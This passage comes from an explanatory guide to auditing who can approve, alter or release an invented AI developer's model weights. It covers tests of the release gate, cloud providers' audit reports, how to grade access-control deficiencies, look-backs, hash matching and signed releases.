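- point the serving software at the unapproved version
- overwrite the file behind an approved version
- take ownership of the model and then move the label

Every attempt should fail. The auditor should then try to release a properly approved version, and that release should succeed. Without this second step, the auditor could mistake a mistyped command or a broken test system for a working gate.

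The auditors at CBP used penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) alongside interviews, documents and observation. According to Jamison, the audit found more than 100 unauthorised ways for users to gain administrator-level permissions.

A failed access attempt is strong evidence about only one account, one set of routes and one day. PCAOB warns that observing a procedure provides evidence only for that moment, and that people may behave differently when watched. Software behaves the same whether or not someone is watching, but an administrator could tighten a setting the evening before the test. The auditor therefore compares the test system's settings with those in production and searches the change log to see whether they were different earlier in the year. If the test took place in September, the auditor also needs evidence for October to December. How much depends largely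 on the risk of the control and whether anything important has changed since the test.

### The cloud provider's part

Most developers rent some of these systems, and a cloud company is unlikely to let each customer's auditor inspect its data centres. Instead, it can hire an independent auditor to examine its controls and share the resulting report with customers. These reports come in two types:

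| | Type 1 report | Type 2 report |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Design of the controls | Design and operation of the controls |
| Time | One date | A period |
| Use for reliance over a year | Helps the auditor understand the system | Can be evidence that the provider's controls worked |

GAO tells auditors to get a type 2 report if they want to use it as evidence that controls worked. Even a type 2 report may not cover the whole period being audited. A provider's report for the 12 months to 30 September leaves out the last 92 days of the invented developer's year. When the gap is significant, PCAOB says the auditor should ask management about any changes at the provider since the report and consider gathering more evidence. The longer the gap and the more important the service, the more evidence the auditor is likely to need.

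A good report on a provider also does not cover the controls that the provider assumes its customers will operate themselves, which GAO calls complementary user-entity controls. The provider's auditor might confirm that the storage service enforces its permissions correctly, but the report would be just as favourable if the invented developer gave write access to all 900 staff.

A registry vendor that runs its service on another company's cloud can leave that cloud out of its report. This is called the carve-out method. The auditor then has to get evidence about the cloud separately, perhaps from the cloud company's own type 2 report.

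AI developers also commission such reports on themselves, often a "SOC 2 Type II" report. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that the report covers the training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. A report covering only the website where customers log in would be of little help in determining who could replace the weights.

### The auditor's own access

By the end of this work, the auditor has a file listing every identity that can affect a release and how each one could do it, which would be very useful to an attacker. Audit offices have access problems too. *Management Alert* (2026), from the Office of Inspector General at the US National Archives (NARA OIG), concerned access control vulnerabilities affecting the office's own electronic records.

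The auditor's need for good evidence also conflicts with the need to limit access. The PCAOB considers evidence that auditors obtain directly more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly, which favours giving the auditor an account in every system. But this would give an outsider broad access while the developer is trying to reduce the number of people with access.

For most tests, read-only access to permissions and logs is enough. The auditor never needs a copy of the weights, because one of the developer's engineers can compute the hash of the file in service while the auditor watches and checks the command. An administrator can run the more sensitive queries the same way. The attempts to get past the gate require write access, but only in the test system.

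The developer should give the auditor's account an end date, log its use and include it in the next access review. It should also delete the test accounts and the harmless model as soon as the auditor has recorded the results. The next year's auditor can then include this year's auditor in the list of leavers when checking that access was withdrawn.

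## Which access findings end reliance on the approval, and which do not?

The invented developer has 900 staff and a year of job changes behind it, so an audit will almost certainly find faults in its access controls. The auditor must then decide which faults are serious enough that the registry's approvals no longer show what customers received. Some findings that sound alarming don't affect the approvals, while a routine-sounding finding about who can edit a log can make several others much more serious.

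### From a deviation to a deficiency

GAO calls an instance in which a control didn't work as the auditor expected a deviation. A deviation may reveal a deficiency, which is a fault that leaves errors unprevented and undetected. There are three classes:

- **Design:** the control is missing, or wouldn't achieve its purpose even if everyone followed it. The developer's checklist for leavers, for example, doesn't mention personal registry tokens.
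- **Implementation:** the design is sound, but nobody put it into effect properly. The policy might require two approvals while the registry's settings require only one.
- **Operation:** the control exists but doesn't work consistently, or the person performing it lacks the authority or competence. Nobody reviewed the emergency use of 24 August, although the developer's process required it.

The PCAOB has only two classes, design and operation. A separate class for implementation is useful for a registry because its controls depend heavily on settings that someone may never have switched on.

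The auditor can use a finding's class to decide where else to look. If the checklist omits tokens, all 40 people who left that year may have kept one, whereas a missed review could be a single lapse. KPMG's *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025), a handbook for company managers, warns against describing a deficiency by the error that revealed it. A developer that records the deficiency as "a token stayed open for 78 days" may revoke that token and leave the checklist unchanged.

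Before reaching a conclusion, the auditor finds out why the deviation happened and tells management. Management may point to a compensating control, which is another control that achieves the same objective. Under GAO's manual, the auditor needs evidence that the compensating control is well designed, in place and working. Even if it is, the auditor still tells management about the deviation.

Suppose too many people can overwrite the developer's weights, and management points to a program that compares the file in service with the approved one every midnight. The auditor has to test that program. The midnight comparison would miss a change if someone replaced the approved file at 09:00 and restored it at 17:00, so customers could get the wrong model for eight hours. The PCAOB requires a compensating control to be precise enough to catch an error that matters, and this one probably isn't.

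### Why a clean record is not enough

Management may also argue that no unapproved model has ever reached customers. This doesn't prove that the control works, just as an absence of errors in a company's accounts doesn't prove that its accounting controls work. Under paragraph B9 of the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, however, the absence of errors should influence how much testing the auditor does.

In an example from KPMG, a company installed software that transferred data between two systems and produced a report whenever a transfer was incomplete. No such report had appeared all year. But anyone with access to the setting could switch the reports off without triggering an alert, and the software kept no record of who had changed it. The absence of reports could mean that every transfer had worked or that someone had switched the reports off.

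A developer whose alert for unapproved releases has never gone off is in the same position until someone checks that the alert was on.

The severity of a deficiency depends on what could have happened. KPMG treats the actual error as the minimum when estimating how large the error could have been. If someone used a stolen key to release a harmless test model for a minute, the auditor should consider what else that key could have released.

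### Four questions about an access right

An auditor can sort access findings with four questions. They derive from auditing standards and guidance, none of which states them in this form.

1. Could the right change the approval, the production label, the weights or the permissions that protect them?
2. Could its holder do this alone?
3. Did the right exist at any time during the audit period?
4. Can records that the holder could not alter show that nobody misused it?

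A finding ends reliance if the first three answers are yes and the fourth is no. If the developer doesn't know an answer, the auditor should assume the worse one. The Institute of Internal Auditors' guide *GAIT for IT General Control Deficiency Assessment* (2008) similarly requires the assessor to show why the failure of an important control is not serious.

The question about what a right can change comes from the same guide, which traces each fault to the automated controls that depend on it. The question about whether the holder could act alone reflects the PCAOB's acknowledgement that people can defeat any internal control by colluding. The developer's rule is only that no single person can release a model, so a right that is useless without an accomplice does not violate it.

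The dates matter because a control must work for the whole period of reliance. A right that an administrator grants on 9 January can't affect the previous year's releases, but removing a right in November doesn't change the fact that someone held it for the previous ten months.

The question about records applies GAO's rule on compensating controls. Without that rule, hardly anyone could rely on a registry, because every registry needs an administrator. At the invented developer, 33 identities can each change a release alone, and some of them need that access for their work. A protected log can compensate for this access, provided the auditor also tests the log.

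A finding need not end reliance on every approval. The Institute of Internal Auditors gives the example of limits on the most powerful operating-system account, which may work on some servers but not others. If a fault exposed one model's storage from March to May, the auditor might still rely on the approvals for other models, and for that model in other months.

### Eight findings

Suppose the audit of the invented developer produces eight findings. The registry's log goes to a separate store, and the serving software's log goes to another store that a different team runs. Nobody logged writes to weight storage. Every row of the table except the last assumes that nobody could edit the registry's log.

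| Finding | Can it change a release? | Alone? | During the period? | Can protected records rule out misuse? | Effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four registry administrators share one account | Yes, through the label and permissions | Yes | All year | Only if every change has an explanation | Ends until a look-back explains every change |
| One person can submit and approve a version | Yes, through the approval | No | From 1 June | Yes | Continues, except for versions she both submitted and approved |
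| A leaver's token worked for 78 days | Yes, through the label | Yes | 3 March to 20 May | Yes | Continues after a clean look-back |
| A late access review found nothing | No | Not applicable | Yes | Not needed | Continues |
| 40 engineers can read the release pipeline's key | Yes, through the label and weights | Yes | All year | No, because nobody logged writes to storage | Ends |
| Nobody reviewed one emergency use | Yes, through the label | Yes | 24 August | Yes, and they show one improper release | Continues for other releases |
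| Too many people can read the weights | No | Not applicable | All year | Not needed | Continues |
| Registry administrators can edit the registry's log | Yes, through their existing rights | Yes | All year | No | Ends, and reopens other findings |

Excess read access belongs in the auditor's report as a theft risk, but it doesn't affect the approvals unless it includes a password or key that lets someone release a model.

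**The late review** is a delayed check on access rights, not an access right itself. Suppose the reviewers finished the July review five weeks late and refused nothing. That is weak evidence that every right was appropriate, since reviewers miss wrong rights, but the auditor can recalculate who had access during those five weeks. If every right was appropriate, the delay didn't affect releases. If one wasn't, the auditor applies the four questions to that right. The PCAOB doesn't require a control to operate without any deviation to count as effective.

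The researcher who joined the approvers on 1 June **can both submit and approve** a release. She still needs a second approver, so she can't release a model alone through the gate. Suppose the developer made 15 releases between that date and the end of the year, and she both submitted and approved two of them. Each of those two had only one independent approval. The auditor can rely on the approvals for the other 13 and ask what the developer has done about the two.

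Management could argue that one independent approval is enough, but the argument is weak here because the developer requires two approvers so that no single judgement decides a release. The Institute of Internal Auditors accepts the argument when a company collects two approvals for convenience and one achieves the control's objective. In that case, a missing second approval needn't be a failure. If the developer would accept one approval, it should change the rule for everyone.

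She also owned the production model for her first two weeks as an approver. During those weeks she could move the label by herself, so the auditor has to check the registry's log as well as the approvals.

**The leaver's token** survived because the developer's leaver process didn't cover it. Suppose the leaver also owned the production model but couldn't write to weight storage. Anyone with a copy of the token could then have changed a release, and five or six fortnightly releases fell within the 78 days. The auditor searches the registry's log for every use of the token. If the leaver's old script kept running each night and only read the model's entry, the auditor will find many uses but no misuse. The finding would be much less serious if the token could give only one of the two approvals.

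**The shared administrator account** is a less serious finding than it sounds, because each administrator could do the same things from a personal account. Sharing mainly makes it harder to establish who made a change. Suppose the log shows 212 changes in the year, and 203 match a request. The auditor could ask whoever made each of the other nine if the accounts were separate, but with a shared account, all four administrators can say that someone else did it.

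The auditor can still check what each change led to. If one of the nine changes added an approver on 6 May, the auditor checks whether that person approved anything and whether anyone else could have used the new account. Reliance stays suspended until the auditor has resolved all nine changes. If the administrators didn't change the password when a colleague left, that former colleague could also have made the changes.

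**The emergency use** is the only one of these findings in which something is known to have gone wrong. Customers received version 26 for 25 minutes with only one of its two approvals. The auditor can't rely on the approval for that release and should report the exception. But the hashes and logs show that the problem was limited to those minutes, and someone reviewed the other four emergency uses. The Institute of Internal Auditors first asks whether an exception is isolated or shows that a control has failed. This release looks isolated, though missing one review in five suggests that the review process needs work.

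**The pipeline key** belongs to release-bot, the service account that moves the label. Suppose the key also allows writes to weight storage. The registry's log shows that every label change pointed to an approved version, so the auditor has good evidence about the label. But any of the 40 engineers could have used the key to replace the file behind an approved version, and no log would show it.

The Institute of Internal Auditors gives a similar example, in which a company fails to limit who has database administrator powers but monitors changes to its general ledger, the main record of its accounts. The monitoring may be enough to protect the ledger, but if it doesn't cover the separate records of bills the company owes, the control has probably failed for those records. Similarly, release-bot's key leaves the weights exposed even though the label is covered. Customers need both to be right,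 so reliance on the approval ends.

### When administrators can edit the log

Each of the developer's four registry administrators can move the production label on their own. If they can also edit the log of label changes, any of them could release an unapproved version and erase the evidence. Having both permissions ends reliance on the approval, even if the auditor finds nothing else wrong.

It also changes the answers about other findings. The people using the shared account could have deleted entries from its log, so the log is no longer reliable as a complete record. An auditor who counted 212 changes in it can't know whether there were more.

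An empty search result no longer shows that nobody used the leaver's token, even though she couldn't edit the log herself. A former colleague with a copy of her script might be an administrator, and so could have used the token and deleted the entries. Administrators might also have deleted entries for an innocent reason, such as saving space. The auditor could have closed this finding in an afternoon, but now can't tell from the log whether anyone used the token during the 78 days.

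The evidence about the emergency use comes from more than one log. Another team keeps the serving software's log, so its hashes still show which files the software loaded. But the registry's record is now doubtful, both on who moved the label and on whether the emergency account granted anyone a new right that night.

A rough calculation shows how much the log matters. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone misused a right during the year, and a protected log would reveal misuse 95% of the time. The chance of misuse that nobody can detect is

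0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If the person who misused the right could also edit the log, the log might contain almost no evidence of the misuse. The chance would then be close to 2%, about 20 times as high. The figures are invented, but the increase comes from the same person being able to misuse the right and edit the log.

A guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors illustrates the same point with dollar amounts. If two unrelated faults each have a 10% chance of causing a $1 million error, there is only a 1% chance that both will, for a total error of $2 million. If the faults are related, the chance could be much higher. Under the guide, assessors therefore group faults that affect the same objective, then group failed objectives that affect the same automated control.

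Combinations of findings can also change whether someone can act alone. The researcher who can both submit and approve needs a second approver, unless she is also one of the 40 engineers who can read release-bot's key. After listing all the findings, the auditor should therefore ask the four questions again, using each person's combined access.

### What can restore reliance

The quickest remedy is often a look-back, an examination of past records to find out whether anyone misused a right. For the leaver's token, it has five steps:

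1. Set the period, from the engineer's departure on 3 March to the token's revocation on 20 May.
2. Confirm that the log is complete, for example by checking that it contains every known release from those weeks.
3. List everything that anyone did with the token.
4. Match each change to a request or an approval.
5. Check whether the token gave anyone another right, and if so, extend the search until that right ended.

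Someone who never held the right should do this work. If part of the log is missing, the auditor can limit the effect to releases made during the gap. For example, if the entries for 3 to 31 March are gone and the developer made two releases in that time, the auditor can stop relying on the gate for those two and trace each directly from the served file to its approvals.

A clean look-back is evidence, despite the rule that a clean record proves nothing, because the auditor has searched for a particular action in records that would show it, instead of noting that nobody has complained. It doesn't make the access control effective. The leaver process was still faulty, the auditor still reports it, and an opinion on whether the developer's access controls worked would have to take that into account. But an auditor who only needs to know whether the year's approvals held can rely on the gate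 and the log together for those 78 days.

A look-back can't help with release-bot's key, because nobody logged writes to weight storage. The developer can instead match the hash of every model it served to an approval. If it made 26 releases in the year and each of 120 servers loaded every release once, the serving log should contain 3,120 hashes. Software can compare all of them with the 26 approved hashes in seconds, so sampling is unnecessary. If they all match, the developer served no substitute file, regardless of how many engineers could have written one.

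The comparison proves this only under certain conditions:

- The serving software calculated each hash from the file it loaded, and didn't copy the hash from the registry.
- The approvers' records contain the hash of the version they approved, and the people who can write to storage can't edit it.
- The log covers every server that answered customers.

Developers often compress or convert weights before serving them, which changes the hash. The auditor then needs either an approved hash for the converted file or evidence that the developer converted it from the approved file. Small add-on files that adjust a model's behaviour also need hashes, as do the filters and settings that came with the approved version.

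Comparing hashes also can't detect a change made after the model is loaded. Zhang and colleagues list a compromised registry and tampering with the running environment as separate ways to corrupt a model in service. An intruder who alters the weights in a server's memory leaves the original file and its hash unchanged.

A matching hash also can't rule out forged approvals. If an administrator could have written both approvals into the registry, the match shows only that customers got the version the registry lists as approved. The auditor could ask the approvers to confirm what they approved. With 26 releases and two approvals each, that means 52 confirmations, ideally checked against messages or notes that the administrators couldn't change. Approvers may not remember a release from ten months ago, but they would probably notice one they had never heard of.

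### Who holds the signing key?

Comparing hashes detects a substituted file after customers have used it, whereas signed releases can stop the serving software from loading one. Once a version has its approvals, someone uses a secret key to create a digital signature from the file's hash. The serving software has a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. Before loading a file, the software calculates the file's hash and checks the signature against it. If the two don't match, it doesn't load the file.

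An engineer who overwrites version 12 can't get the new file loaded without a valid signature. This makes write access to storage much less dangerous, though the engineer could still cause an outage by damaging the file.

The protection depends on who can use the secret key. If release-bot holds it and 40 engineers can read release-bot's credentials, any of them can sign a substitute. Keeping the key in a secure hardware device prevents people from copying it, but anyone who can tell the device to sign can still sign a substitute. If the registry signs a version automatically once it records two approvals, anyone who can forge the approvals can get a signature.

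| Who can sign | Who could get an unapproved file loaded |
|---|---|
| The release pipeline | Anyone who can act as the pipeline or edit its job |
| The registry, after two recorded approvals | Anyone who can forge approvals or change the list of approvers |
| One security officer | That officer |
| Any two of the six approvers, each with a separate key | Two approvers acting together |

Giving each approver a separate key comes closest to the developer's own rule. The serving software would require two valid signatures from different approvers, neither of whom trained the model. A registry administrator could edit the approval records but couldn't produce the signatures.

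In every row, someone who can change the serving software can also turn the check off or replace the list of public keys with their own. Those people belong on the auditor's list even if they never handle a signing key. The developer also needs a way to withdraw signatures, because otherwise an old version with a known safety fault will keep passing the check.

If the developer introduces signing on 1 October, the auditor may be able to rely on it for the last three months of the year but needs other evidence for the first nine. KPMG rejects the idea that a deficiency becomes less severe because management has learned from it.

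### How far does an access failure spread?

Auditors have long disagreed about how seriously to take faults in IT general controls. Some hold that an access failure matters only because of its effect on automated controls. Others hold that some failures are so pervasive that they remove support from every control in the same systems, even if no one can show how they affect each one.

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *GAIT Methodology* (2007) sets out the narrow view for financial audits. It starts from the possible errors in the accounts, determines which software functions are needed to prevent or detect them, and then identifies the general controls that protect those functions. An auditor can leave out a general control that looks important if none of those functions depends on it.

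The institute's 2008 guide applies this reasoning to faults. A fault is serious only if there is a reasonable possibility that it defeats a control objective, that an automated control then fails, and that a significant error in the accounts goes unnoticed as a result. The guide updates a 2004 framework by representatives of nine accounting firms. Neither the PCAOB nor the US securities regulator formally adopted that framework.

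The narrow view can keep auditors from wasting effort on faults that don't matter. A participant in the GAIT project, writing for IT Revolution, describes audits that caused chaos over IT findings when the control that would have caught an error was a manual reconciliation later in the process. The narrow view also explains why excess read access doesn't end reliance in the case of the invented developer, since an auditor could never rely on any registry if every access fault ended reliance.

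The objection is that nobody can trace every path. An engineer's forgotten cloud account had no role in the registry, but it could have let an intruder replace a model's weights. A chain drawn up in advance might have omitted that account. The same participant describes managers arguing their way out of findings after the fact, which is easier when the auditor has to prove each link.

The two views are closer than they first appear, because both consider deficiencies together. The nine firms' final version also covered other pervasive controls and how to weigh deficiencies in combination, according to Governance Focus' *Auditors Issue Joint Framework for Evaluating Internal Control Deficiencies* (2005). The Institute of Internal Auditors ends its own assessment by looking beyond the individual links and asking whether there are so many faults that a reasonable person would doubt management's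 attention to control, and whether the faults share a cause such as an understaffed security team.

The narrow view also gives stricter results for model releases than for accounts. Accounts pass through many later checks, and a small error may not matter, but a model's weights go from storage to the serving software, where one wrong file can reach every customer. Customers might not notice a slightly altered model, so the developer can't rely on normal use to reveal it. Unless the developer matches hashes or checks signatures, it may have no equivalent of the manual reconciliation to catch the error.

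The views still differ about faults outside the registry. Suppose the auditor learns that the developer was late to close nine leavers' accounts in its payroll system. On the narrow view, this has nothing to do with the registry, but on the broad view it matters because the same HR notices trigger the removal of registry access.

The auditor can check whether the payroll fault affected the registry by comparing the full list of leavers with every access right in the release systems. If the comparison is complete and no leaver still has access, the fault didn't affect the registry. The auditor should therefore test more after finding a pervasive fault, but only sometimes needs to stop relying on the approvals.

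That solution requires trustworthy records. If the HR list, the identity system or the logs are faulty, the auditor has nothing reliable to match against and can't show which controls were unaffected. The broad view is then safer, and the auditor should stop relying on any approval that those records were supposed to support.
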